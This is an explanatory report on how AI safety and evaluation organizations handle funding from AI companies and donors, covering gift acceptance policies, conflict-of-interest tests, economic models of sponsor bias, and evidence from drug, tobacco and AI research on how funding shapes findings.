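# Gift acceptance policies and funding independence for AI safety and evaluation organizations

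## Who pays AI evaluators, and what independence means

A gift acceptance policy is an organization's written rules on whose money it takes, on what terms, who decides, and what it makes public. Universities, museums and charities have long used such policies. Organizations that test AI systems or research their safety need them too, because much of the money available to them comes from AI companies, from people who work there, or from donors whose wealth depends on how well those companies do. The companies that matter most here are frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which develop the most capable models.

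### What evaluators do, and who relies on them

An evaluator is an outside organization that tests an AI system or examines a developer's safety practices and reports what it finds. Most specialize. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures what AI agents can do on a computer and studies whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research concentrates on deception by models, and SecureBio on biological risks. Governments also run evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute. The field is small, with a few hundred specialized full-time employees according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Other nonprofits do related research, including Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, and FAR.AI, which does technical safety research and some paid testing.

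An auditor checks a company's claims or practices against a stated standard, and needs enough access to do so. METR had neither the access nor the standing to audit GPT-4 and Claude when it ran its early tests of them. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and had no formal assurance that the results would inform a release decision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes reviewing a developer's own assessment for accuracy and sound reasoning from testing the developer's safety claims by different methods. An embedded evaluator is a person from another organization who works inside an AI company with close to an employee's access.

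The people who read AI evaluations cannot do them themselves. Businesses want to know whether a model is safe to build on. Insurers need data to price AI risks, and Brundage and colleagues note that some now exclude AI-related harms altogether. Regulators have begun to require outside testing. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must undergo independent external evaluation, to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. NAAIMES (2026), a network of public AI bodies from nine countries and the European Union, calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), AI companies also increasingly rely on external evaluations to assess dangerous capabilities before release, though they often give the evaluators limited access and little time.

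Few of these readers can repeat a test, because the model may be unreleased, the prompts private and the contract confidential. The rest have to judge the evaluator instead, and who paid the evaluator is one of the few things they can look up.

### How money and help reach evaluators

Brundage and colleagues describe current funding for AI assessment as a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier AI companies. In practice, the money comes through seven channels, listed here from the payer who could react most directly to an unwelcome finding to the one who could react least directly. The order is based on reasoning about what each payer could do, not on data about what payers have done.

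1. Fees from the company under examination. The company sees the finding early and decides whether to hire the same evaluator again. Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), clients generally pay fair market value. SecureBio asks some for-profit firms to cover its costs and takes no funding for other engagements. Few companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that loses one client may struggle to replace it.
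2. In-kind support from that company, meaning help other than money, such as free use of models, computing power, data or office space. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses significant free tokens, the units by which companies meter the use of a model. An evaluator that loses free credits can buy more. Nobody else can supply early access to an unreleased model, and there the pressure is as direct as with fees.
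3. Gifts from AI companies. A gift buys no particular test, so the company has no contract to end when it dislikes a result. It can still decline to give again.
4. Gifts from company employees. An employee who gives privately cannot usually cut off the evaluator's access, but may own shares that a damaging report would make less valuable. METR was once open to such gifts within limits, according to Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, and now refuses them.
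5. Foundation grants. A foundation has no model to sell and usually reacts only when a grant comes up for renewal. Whether it has a stake in the findings depends on where its wealth comes from and what it still owns.
6. Government money. METR has received support from the UK AI Security Institute and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Officials may dislike a finding that embarrasses their policy, but budgets and procurement rules slow any response.
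7. Pooled funds, in which several payers contribute and a separate body hands the money out, so that no payer chooses its own examiner. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes one into which frontier AI companies would pay. An unhappy contributor could leave such a pool but could not aim the loss at one evaluator. The people who run the pool could, which makes their own ties important.

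Independence depends on how much the recipient needs the money, as well as on how direct the funding is. MATS's *Financial Transparency*, the public accounts of a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, shows that direct support from AI companies can be a small part of a recipient's funding. MATS lists about $20.9 million in cash gifts for 2025, of which about $15.5 million, or 74 percent, came from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. Its in-kind support from AI companies is much smaller: a Google award worth $100,000 in 2025 and access to OpenAI's products worth $120,000 in 2026. MATS could lose OpenAI's gift with little trouble, but most of the program would need a new funder if Coefficient Giving withdrew.

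Some financial ties involve no payer. Epoch AI's *Funders* page, which lists its donors and clients, also discloses that the organization holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. Nobody can threaten to withdraw that money, but its value rises and falls with the industry that Epoch AI studies. A policy that covers only incoming gifts would miss these holdings.

### What a gift acceptance policy contains

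A policy usually starts with the donors whose money the organization will not take. METR's exclusion covers donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. The words "at the direction of" matter because large gifts often travel through intermediaries. A donor-advised fund, for instance, is an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants, and the charity's name may be the only one on the transfer. Epoch AI's list includes a $600,000 gift of this kind from the investor Jaan Tallinn, and Coefficient Giving's money reached MATS through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both recipients published the original funder's name.

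Organizations therefore need to find out who a gift really comes from, how that person made the money, what they own now, and whether they have faced legal or regulatory action. Checking every $50 donation this way would waste time, so a workable policy only requires checks above a set amount.

The policy then has to specify who approves gifts. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* makes the organization's leadership responsible for approving every consulting engagement, based on its fit with the mission. This is quick, but leaders also have to meet payroll, so a large gift tempts them most when money is short. Having a board committee decide on large or doubtful gifts separates that decision from the responsibility for payroll, provided the committee has no ties to the donor.

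Limits on the conditions funders can attach protect the work after the money arrives. Apollo Research and SecureBio both refuse pay that depends on results. FAR.AI keeps a right to publish insights that reveal nothing confidential, and has turned down contracts that restricted that right. Unrestricted grants have the loosest terms, since the recipient may spend them on any part of its work. METR's *Why donate?* describes gifts that an intermediary batches together and passes on to METR as unrestricted funding. A donor who sets no conditions cannot steer a project but can still stop giving. Brundage and colleagues make the same point about auditors' fees, noting that auditors may believe their next contract depends on the result even when their current pay does not.

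An evaluator can limit its dependence on a funder by capping that funder's share of its revenue. FAR.AI limits revenue from for-profit AI developers, and from charities acting on their behalf, to 10 percent of its annual total. Brundage and colleagues report that in other fields, the usual benchmark for worrying dependence is 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's fees from a single client. FAR.AI's limit is stricter because it counts all developers together. Many evaluators could not meet either figure if they relied on fees, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold because there are so few possible clients. A cap also has to count everything the payer buys. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting.

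Evaluators can disclose their funding on their websites or in individual reports. Epoch AI names donors of $70,000 or more on its website, and may leave out engagements under $30,000. SecureBio states in each public report whether it took funding for that assessment, so readers see this alongside the result. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposed reporting template for AI evaluations, would go further and have evaluators report how they were selected and what incentives came with their compensation. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, set minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations in its AEF-1 standard, which requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

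The last part is a rule for returning money, which covers what events trigger a review, who conducts it, and what happens if the organization has already spent the gift. Neither FAR.AI's transparency page nor Epoch AI's funders page contains such a rule. An organization without one has to write it while already answering reporters' questions about the gift.

### Interested funders and disgraced donors

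These rules serve two different purposes, and an invented example of each shows why they need separate treatment.

Suppose a company called Halden AI pays a nonprofit $300,000 to test whether Halden's new model could help someone make a pathogen. Halden obeys the law and has a good reputation, but it plans to release the model in three weeks, and a bad result would delay the release. Halden is an interested funder because it stands to gain or lose from what the funded work finds.

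Now suppose a property developer gives the same nonprofit $300,000 for general costs. She owns no AI shares and never asks about a result. Two years later, a court convicts her of defrauding her tenants. She is now a disgraced donor, meaning that her conduct discredits the nonprofit even though she had no stake in its findings.

A ban on AI company money would have stopped Halden's payment but allowed the developer's. Halden has a clean record and would have passed a background check, which would have caught the developer only if signs of the fraud were already visible. The 10 percent cap makes the nonprofit less afraid of losing Halden's money, but it gives little protection against the developer, since news coverage of her trial can name the nonprofit even if her gift was 1 percent of its budget. Disclosing Halden's payment helps readers decide how far to trust the pathogen test. Disclosing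 the developer's gift would not help them judge whether any test was sound, though it spares the nonprofit a charge of concealment. Returning the developer's gift can distance the nonprofit from her, but repaying Halden after publication would not remove any bias from the report.

An organization can usually see a funder's interest when the money is offered, and can refuse or manage it then. Disgrace often comes later, so advance screening will always miss some of it. One person can also present both problems, as when the founder of an AI company funds its evaluators and then faces criminal charges. A policy written for only one problem would leave the other unaddressed.

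### Independence in fact and in appearance

A funder with a stake in an evaluation's result creates a conflict of interest, which is a financial or personal tie that could bias a judgment. The tie is a conflict whether or not it causes bias, so having one doesn't prove misconduct. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) likewise defines a conflict by its potential to compromise a researcher's judgment, and it requires staff to avoid or mitigate perceived conflicts as well as real ones.

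An evaluator is independent in fact if its ties do not affect its findings. It is independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew all its ties would still trust the findings. An evaluator can have either kind of independence without the other. A tester who owns shares in the company she evaluates may report exactly what she saw and still not be trusted. Another evaluator may take no company money and give outsiders no reason to object, but soften a paragraph of its report to keep its early access to the next model.

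*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's conflict of interest policy, which turns the second standard into a procedure. METR's staff write down the full details of any potential conflict among the people working on a risk assessment and what each of them contributed. They then imagine publishing this account and ask whether a reasonable person with no affiliation to METR would "have materially less trust in the assessment".

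The imagined outsider knows everything, so an evaluator cannot pass the test by hiding a tie. The word "materially" excludes trivial ties. Because the account includes each person's contribution, the same tie can pass in one role and fail in another. A former Halden employee who still holds shares might be allowed to maintain the nonprofit's computers, but not to grade the pathogen test. The usual remedy when a tie fails is recusal, which keeps the person out of the work the conflict affects. Apollo Research recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organization under evaluation. In so small a field, recusal can exclude people whose expertise is needed. Brundage and colleagues point out that many of the experts hold equity in frontier AI companies, and former employees of private companies may find it hard to sell at short notice. As a compromise, they would bar lead auditors from holding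 direct equity in the company they audit and have everyone else on the team disclose theirs.

Recusal does not work for a funder's conflict of interest, because an organization cannot exclude its main donor's influence from a decision. The passage that Bak-Coleman quotes concerns conflicts among staff, but Bak-Coleman, a researcher critical of the evaluation field, applies the test to money. He traces links from billionaires who invest in AI companies, through the charities they fund, to the evaluators those charities support, and asks whether the public would accept the same structure around an oil company. He also objects that an organization cannot vouch for its own independence. This is a fair criticism of METR's procedure, in which METR's own staff imagine what an outsider would think. Publishing the account and letting real outsiders respond would be a harder test.

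His map of ties is evidence of how independent evaluators appear. It does not show that a donor changed any finding, and it could not, because nobody can read the report that the same evaluator would have written with different funding. Evidence of whether evaluators are actually independent has to come from comparing many sponsored findings with unsponsored ones on the same question, or from experiments that change who pays and keep the rest of the work the same.

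## How money can shape findings: theory and models

A funder can bias what a field concludes without persuading anyone to misreport. Comparing sponsored with unsponsored work can reveal such a bias but seldom its cause, and the remedy depends on the cause. For example, a contract that protects an evaluator's right to publish doesn't help if the sponsor chose that evaluator for its lenient methods. Philosophers of science have modelled how money shapes a body of work when every researcher is honest, and economists have modelled when a paid examiner gains by slanting a report.

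### Choosing whom to fund

In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress arrhythmias, or irregular heartbeats. Suppressing them seemed likely to save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how drug companies funded the quicker method. Morganroth published prolifically and became influential. After Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989, a large randomized trial showed that the drugs sharply raised the risk of death. By then, the drugs had killed an estimated tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

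Morganroth had favored the same methods before the companies paid him, so the money did not change his mind. Holman and Bruner call this process industrial selection. It requires researchers who differ in their methods, a profession that rewards productivity, and a sponsor free to choose whom to fund.

In their simulation, 20 researchers choose between giving a drug, which succeeds 45 percent of the time, and withholding it, which succeeds 50 percent of the time. Each researcher tries the option that looks better, sees colleagues' results and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Each also has a fixed method that may make the drug look better or worse than it is. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement copies someone else's method, most often that of a productive colleague. The sponsor funds anyone whose method overstates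 the drug's success rate by more than a set margin, such as 3 percentage points. The money pays for extra trials and has no direct effect on anyone's beliefs or methods.

Funded researchers supply more of the evidence and train more of the newcomers, which makes the community less likely to settle on the better option. Larger grants make this worse. If everyone uses the same method, the sponsor cannot select among methods and has no effect.

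Adding a public funder increased the bias when the funder rewarded the most productive researchers, because more money went to people whom industry had already made productive. The community did better when the funder ignored industry-funded trials in judging productivity. A foundation that picks AI evaluators by their record could make the same mistake if companies' decisions to grant or refuse access had determined who could build one.

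The sponsor in this model knows exactly how each researcher's method skews results, which no real sponsor could. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, removed that assumption. Their sponsor learned by trial and error which of 100 researchers produced welcome results, and it could still pull the community away from the truth. Adding a second funder that chose researchers at random weakened the effect. But the sponsor could fund as many researchers as it liked, so the simulation provides little evidence about sponsors with tight budgets.

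AI evaluators also differ in method. One might ask a model a list of dangerous questions, while another spends weeks training the model to show its full abilities. A company that gave early access mainly to the first kind of evaluator would build a reassuring public record, even though every report was accurate. Recusal and fixed fees would not prevent this, because the company's choice of evaluator does not change anyone's judgment. The simulations cannot show whether companies choose evaluators this way. In the simulations, newcomers to a profession also copy its most productive members, which may be a poor fit for a handful of young organizations.

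### Choosing which results to share

A sponsor can also control what outsiders see of the research without changing the research itself. In 1954, the tobacco industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasized research favorable to smoking. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this tactic under the name "selective sharing".

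In one model, scientists compare an established treatment, which works half the time, with a new one that works slightly more often. Policy makers, who do no research, start out doubting the new treatment and revise their beliefs based on what some of the scientists tell them. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and passes on to the policy makers only those in which the new treatment did badly. All of these results are real, and the scientists are unbiased. In many runs, the scientists still correctly concluded that the new treatment was better, while the policy makers became almost certain that it was worse.

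The propagandist depends on results that are misleading by chance, which small studies often produce. If the new treatment works 55 percent of the time, the binomial formula gives a 26 percent chance that a study of 10 patients will show it working less than half the time. The chance falls to about 13 percent with 100 patients and below 0.1 percent with 1,000.

Weatherall and colleagues describe the average outcome as a tug of war:

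*next belief = Y<sub>P</sub> × Y<sub>S</sub> × current belief*

Here "belief" is the probability a policy maker assigns to the truth. Y<sub>S</sub> is the scientists' influence, which is always above 1, and Y<sub>P</sub> is the propagandist's, which is always below 1. If their product is below 1, policy makers drift away from the truth, and they drift further the longer the scientific debate lasts.

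A propagandist can also run its own studies and publish only the convenient ones, which works best when each study is tiny. Someone who can afford 1,000 trials of the 55 percent treatment could run 1,000 one-patient studies and publish the roughly 450 failures. A single study of all 1,000 patients would almost certainly favor the treatment and leave nothing to publish. In large fields with hard questions, though, sharing other people's results often misled policy makers more and cost less. Disclosing who paid for each study would not expose this sharing, since the propagandist paid for none of the studies it shared.

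In the model, policy makers never consider what the propagandist left out, as real readers sometimes do, but those who listened to more scientists were harder to mislead. Weatherall and colleagues say their model shows that propaganda of this kind could occur, and they rely on historical evidence to argue that it did. An AI company could do something similar by commissioning several tests and citing only the least concerning result. A public list of every test commissioned would defend against this by letting readers see what was missing.

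### Fees that have not arrived yet

Unlike the researchers in these simulations, auditors worry about their income, and DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling,' and disclosure regulation*, explained why future fees matter more than past ones. As Simunic and Stein (1986) describe her argument in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, an auditor has to learn a new client's business, so the first year costs more than later years. Firms competing for the client therefore bid below cost, a practice known as low-balling. The winner makes up the loss in later years, when fees exceed costs. It loses that yearly surplus if the client leaves early, so the client can use the threat of leaving as leverage.

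A fee the auditor has already received gives the client no such leverage, which is why flat fees solve only part of the problem. An evaluator that charges nothing can also have something to lose, because it may spend months learning a company's systems and building test software for them, work that could be worth little elsewhere.

DeAngelo also identified an incentive for auditors to stay independent. An auditor who shades a report for one client risks losing the others if they find out, so their business works like a bond the auditor forfeits by cheating. She concluded that firms with many clients should be more independent. This assumes that the other clients want an auditor whom outsiders trust. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing, and that DeAngelo largely ignored why clients might want audits of differing quality. The first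 objection matters less for AI evaluators, because their few clients are hard to replace even without a learning curve.

### Ratings that the customer can refuse

Bond issuers pay credit rating agencies to grade their bonds by how likely they are to default. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models an agency that sets a fee, studies an investment and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it publishes the rating. A bad rating therefore earns the agency nothing, so an agency that has seen bad signs must choose between reporting them honestly and collecting its fee.

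Half of the investments are good and never default. Let *e* be the probability that the agency reads an investment correctly, *p* the probability that a bad investment defaults, and *R* the future profit that the agency loses if investors catch it lying. After a bad reading, the investment defaults with probability *e × p*, so the agency inflates the rating when

*fee > e × p × R*

If the agency is right 80 percent of the time and a quarter of bad investments default, inflating a rating costs it 20 percent of *R* on average. Inflating is therefore profitable whenever the fee is higher than that.

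Issuers will pay more for a good rating when many investors take ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect ratings to be more inflated in booms, when investors are trusting and defaults are rare. They also expect more inflation in the ratings of large or repeat customers.

Competition does not fix this in their model. A second agency could give investors more information, but it also lets the issuer collect two opinions and publish the better one. For many parameter values, two agencies serve the market worse than one. This can happen even if no agency lies. Skreta and Veldkamp's *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* presents a model in which issuers gain from shopping for ratings when assets are complex enough for agencies' ratings to differ. Frontier AI models are at least as hard to assess as complex bonds, so honest evaluators will often disagree about them too.

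In Bolton and colleagues' model, paying a rating agency before it rates an issuer removes its reason to inflate the rating, but issuers can still shop around for a better one unless the agency must publish every rating. Bolton and colleagues warn that an agency paid in advance may also do careless work, so someone may have to oversee its methods.

The model takes the value of reputation as given, apart from one extension, and assumes that investors can tell for certain from a default whether the agency lied. Bolton and colleagues call this second assumption "somewhat extreme". It is less realistic for AI evaluation than for bonds. If an evaluator understates how much an AI model could help someone make a pathogen, perhaps nobody will try, and no event will show that the report was wrong.

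### The evaluator's incentive: an invented example

A nonprofit tests models for Halden AI, a fictional company. It earns a surplus of $1 million a year from Halden and expects the work to last five more years. It has just found a problem that would delay a release. If it reports the problem plainly, there is a 30 percent chance that Halden will end the relationship, an expected loss of $1.5 million. If it softens the report, there is a 10 percent chance that someone will find out and that the nonprofit will lose $10 million in other work and grants, an expected loss of $1 million. Reporting the problem plainly therefore has an expected cost $500,000 higher than softening the report.

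| Situation | Expected cost of candor | Expected cost of shading | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden chooses its evaluator | $1.5 million | $1 million | Shading |
| A third party assigns the work, and Halden cannot end it | $0 | $1 million | Candor |
| Halden supplies a tenth of the same total surplus | $150,000 | $1 million | Candor |
| The chance of detection is 20 percent | $1.5 million | $2 million | Candor |

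Assignment by a third party works only if Halden has no say in it. If Halden could complain to the assigning body and still had a 20 percent chance of getting the nonprofit removed, candor would cost the nonprofit $1 million and the advantage of third-party assignment would vanish. Economists tested third-party assignment, along with other changes, on environmental auditors in Gujarat, India.

The third row applies only if the other nine clients don't mind what happened to Halden. If all ten dislike candor, and there is the same 30 percent chance that they leave together, the expected loss is again $1.5 million. Frontier AI companies have similar interests, so spreading income among them may protect an evaluator less than it seems to. A cap on income from all developers combined, like FAR.AI's, avoids this weakness.

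The two costs are equal when the detection rate is only 15 percent. An evaluator could raise that rate by keeping its raw results and letting another team repeat a sample of the tests.

The dollar figures and probabilities are made up, and real evaluators do not know what theirs would be. The calculation also leaves out professional pride, commitment to safety and any sense of obligation after a gift. It treats shading the findings as a deliberate choice, but a tester may stop looking for problems a day early without meaning to favor the donor.

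### When reputation is enough

Defenders of paid evaluation argue that a company gains little from a favorable report that nobody believes, so it has a reason to hire an evaluator known for candor, and the evaluator has a reason to stay candid. *Rating Agencies*, by Cole and Cooley, presents a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound, although buyers of ratings can still hide the ones they dislike.

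Auditing offers some evidence for this view. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, studied 6,747 American companies and the 499 local offices of the large accounting firms that audited them in 1996. Even the largest client accounted for under 0.2 percent of a whole firm's audited sales, but the average client accounted for about 8 percent of its local office's. Among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, an office's bigger clients were more likely to receive a formal warning that they might not survive the year. Offices also allowed bigger clients less discretion in their accounts. Both findings are the opposite of what we would expect if dependence made auditors lenient.

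Reynolds and Francis attribute auditors' stricter treatment of large clients to the larger lawsuits and greater loss of reputation that follow a failed audit of a large company. Their results count against the idea that financial dependence always makes an examiner more lenient. But they estimated fees from clients' sales, and because they assumed that auditors treated small clients objectively, their comparison could not detect leniency toward all clients. An AI evaluator is also unlikely to face lawsuits on the scale that accounting firms risk.

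Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, found that reputation disciplines a rating agency only if enough of its income comes from sources other than complex products. When complex products dominate, the agency in their model is sometimes too lax, and it inflates ratings every time once its reputation is good enough. Evaluators that work only on frontier models do nearly all their work on complex products.

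For reputation to protect findings, errors must also surface while the evaluator still has something to lose, and readers must be able to tell a slanted report from an honest mistake. Some AI evaluations meet these conditions. If a report understates how well a model writes software, users may notice within weeks of the model's release. An understated small chance of catastrophe could go unnoticed for years, so reputation is likely to protect findings about coding ability much better than findings about catastrophic risk.

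## Sponsored and unsponsored research compared

Since the mid-1990s, researchers have looked for the effect of company money on medicine mostly by collecting the published trials of a class of drugs, sorting them by who paid, and counting how often the results in each group favor the drug. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of such studies in the hundreds. The method suits medicine because most trial reports name their funders and many trials address nearly the same question. In computing, many studies count the researchers with company ties, but hardly any compare their findings with those of researchers without such ties.

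### Drug and device trials

The broadest summary is the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues. It combines 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials. Its sponsored group includes both trials that companies ran and trials they paid others to run.

| Outcome | Ratio, sponsored to unsponsored | 95 percent confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
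|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Favorable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 | Not rated |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 of every 100 unsponsored trials favored the drug, about 76 of every 100 sponsored trials would. The last row suggests that some of the bias enters when authors write up their results, so readers can avoid part of it by skipping the summary and reading the data. The estimate for harms is based on four papers and is too imprecise to use. AI safety evaluators mostly look for harms, so the review is least informative about the kind of finding they produce.

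Lundh's team searched for papers only up to 2015, and Cochrane's website still carried the 2017 version in August 2026. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 newer trials with industry sponsors. Results favored the sponsor in 92 percent of the trials funded only by industry and in 80 percent of those that also had other funders. Openness about methods wasn't associated with fewer favorable results. Results favored the sponsor in 90 percent of trials with a publicly available protocol and 84 percent of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

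Some smaller comparisons found no significant effect. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* examined 67 trials of supplements added to infant formula. Conclusions were positive in 32 of 40 industry-funded trials and 7 of 11 with other funders. In hand surgery, *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports positive main outcomes in 46.9 percent of industry-funded trials and 37.3 percent of unfunded ones. The ratio in both studies is about 1.26, almost the same as Cochrane's, but the studies were too small to distinguish a gap of that size from chance. Reliably detecting the difference in the infant formula study would take about 120 trials in each group, by a standard sample-size calculation.

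### Why careful methods are not enough

Lundh and colleagues concluded that the gap reflects an industry bias that standard checks for risk of bias cannot explain. These checks include whether the researchers assigned patients at random, concealed the assignments in advance and reported every outcome they had planned to measure. The review found no difference between sponsored and unsponsored trials on most of these checks, and sponsored trials did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received the drug.

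Those checks measure how well a trial answers its question, but a sponsor can gain a lot by choosing the question. Suppose a company tests its new painkiller against too small a dose of an old one. The new drug would look better even if the randomization and blinding were perfect. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the ways the Cochrane authors said sponsors could influence a study, from the framing of the question to "spin" in the conclusions.

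Trial reports rarely show which of these openings a sponsor used. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) with another drug. All but three measured only surrogate outcomes, such as cholesterol levels, rather than illness or death. Of the 95 that disclosed industry funding, only 20 described the sponsor's role. In 19 of those, the sponsor had supplied the drug, analyzed data or helped with the writing.

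Researchers also have discretion over statistical rules. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares two choices in studies of Meta's platforms. Meta's own researchers accepted a p-value below 0.1 as evidence that Facebook benefits well-being. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this large if there were no real effect.) Studies of possible political harm, which Meta ran with academics, used a strict correction for testing many outcomes at once. One of these studies found a 2.6 percent drop in votes for Trump among people who left the platform. The correction raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, and the researchers called the result not significant, though 0.076 would have met the threshold used for well-being. Because each rule is defensible on its own, a reviewer assessing one paper at a time would see nothing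 wrong.

### Tobacco, nutrition and matters of judgment

The gaps are wider when authors interpret evidence than when they measure something. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, authors with tobacco industry affiliations were 88 times more likely to conclude that passive smoking is harmless. That figure is an odds ratio, which is larger than the corresponding ratio of probabilities. If 90 percent of one group and 10 percent of another reach a conclusion, the odds ratio is 81, but the first group is only nine times as likely to reach it.

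Even so, the difference is very large for reviews of much the same published research. Better drugs or larger samples can't explain it, because review authors don't test drugs or recruit patients. Three quarters of the articles also did not disclose their funding, so most readers could not have taken it into account.

The gap between sponsored and unsponsored research in nutrition falls between those for drug trials and tobacco reviews. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) cites a 2007 analysis of nutrition articles by Lesser and colleagues, in which the ratio of favorable to unfavorable conclusions was about seven times as high in studies funded entirely by industry as in studies with no industry funding.

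Economic studies of statins show how the gap between sponsored and unsponsored research can vary within one subject. The results of these studies depend on assumptions about how long benefits last and what a year of healthy life is worth. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reports that none of 54 sponsored studies reached an unfavorable or neutral conclusion, while 13 of 35 unsponsored ones did. Eleven of those 13 concerned people who did not yet have heart disease, for whom the value of treatment is easier to dispute. For patients who already had it, sponsored and unsponsored studies mostly agreed. This pattern is a reason to worry more about funding's influence on an evaluator's judgment that a model is safe enough to release than on the model's score on a fixed set of questions.

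### Company ties in AI research

In an early count, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) found that more than half of the computer science faculty whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had received money from large technology companies. Their list of 14 companies included Google, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their paper, *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared these companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They did not claim that the technology companies meant to influence anyone, because they had no documents like those that revealed the tobacco companies' motives in litigation.

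Newer counts depend heavily on what qualifies as a tie to industry. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) found that 10 percent of papers at ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged company funding, as did 11 percent of those in language processing. Bosten and Kleinberg instead counted language-processing papers with at least one company-affiliated author, which made up 27.65 percent of 58,687 papers since 2000 and more than a third in 2024. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest.

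In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) examined how funding relates to scientists' use of AI, using 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite AI models. Papers that acknowledged cloud credits from companies were less likely to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. Credits might steer scientists toward closed models, or scientists who already wanted closed models might apply for credits. The authors treat the link only as an association. They grouped philanthropic foundations with companies as private funders, so results for that category cannot isolate the effect of company money.

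None of these studies compared the findings of sponsored and unsponsored research. Gnewuch and Ruas compared citations and found that 12 percent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, against 4 percent of papers with other funders and 2 percent of unfunded papers. This difference affects how widely a biased result would spread, but it is not evidence that the results are biased.

### Undisclosed ties in social media research

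In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) looked for industry ties that authors had not disclosed. They took 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and searched public records for links between the 1,210 authors and Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted an article as having a disclosable tie if any author had worked for one of these companies, received funding from it or collaborated with its employees within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

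By that definition, 49 percent of the articles had a tie, but only 20 percent had one that a reader could find in the article. Among the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie.

The definition is broad. Past collaboration was the most common tie, and a link to Google counted even if the article was about Facebook. Some of these authors may have thought they had nothing to declare. But the search missed many ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public records revealed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

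Some editors and reviewers also had ties. Editors with disclosable ties handled 35 percent of the papers that had an academic editor, and no article mentioned those ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80 percent of the articles had a tie among their authors, editors or reviewers. This is their least certain figure, because they extrapolated from 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named and assumed two reviewers per article.

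They found that tied and independent authors worked on different questions, but did not test whether the two groups reached different findings on the same question. Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms' structure and dynamics shape what happens on them. Companies may have steered researchers toward user behavior, or funded people who already studied it. Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026) quotes Bak-Coleman calling on journals to audit their social media papers and correct the record where authors broke the rules.

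### Comparisons of AI test results

No published study appears to compare frontier AI evaluations by funder. The closest studies examine who reported a result, which doesn't establish who funded it, since a company may have paid the outside tester.

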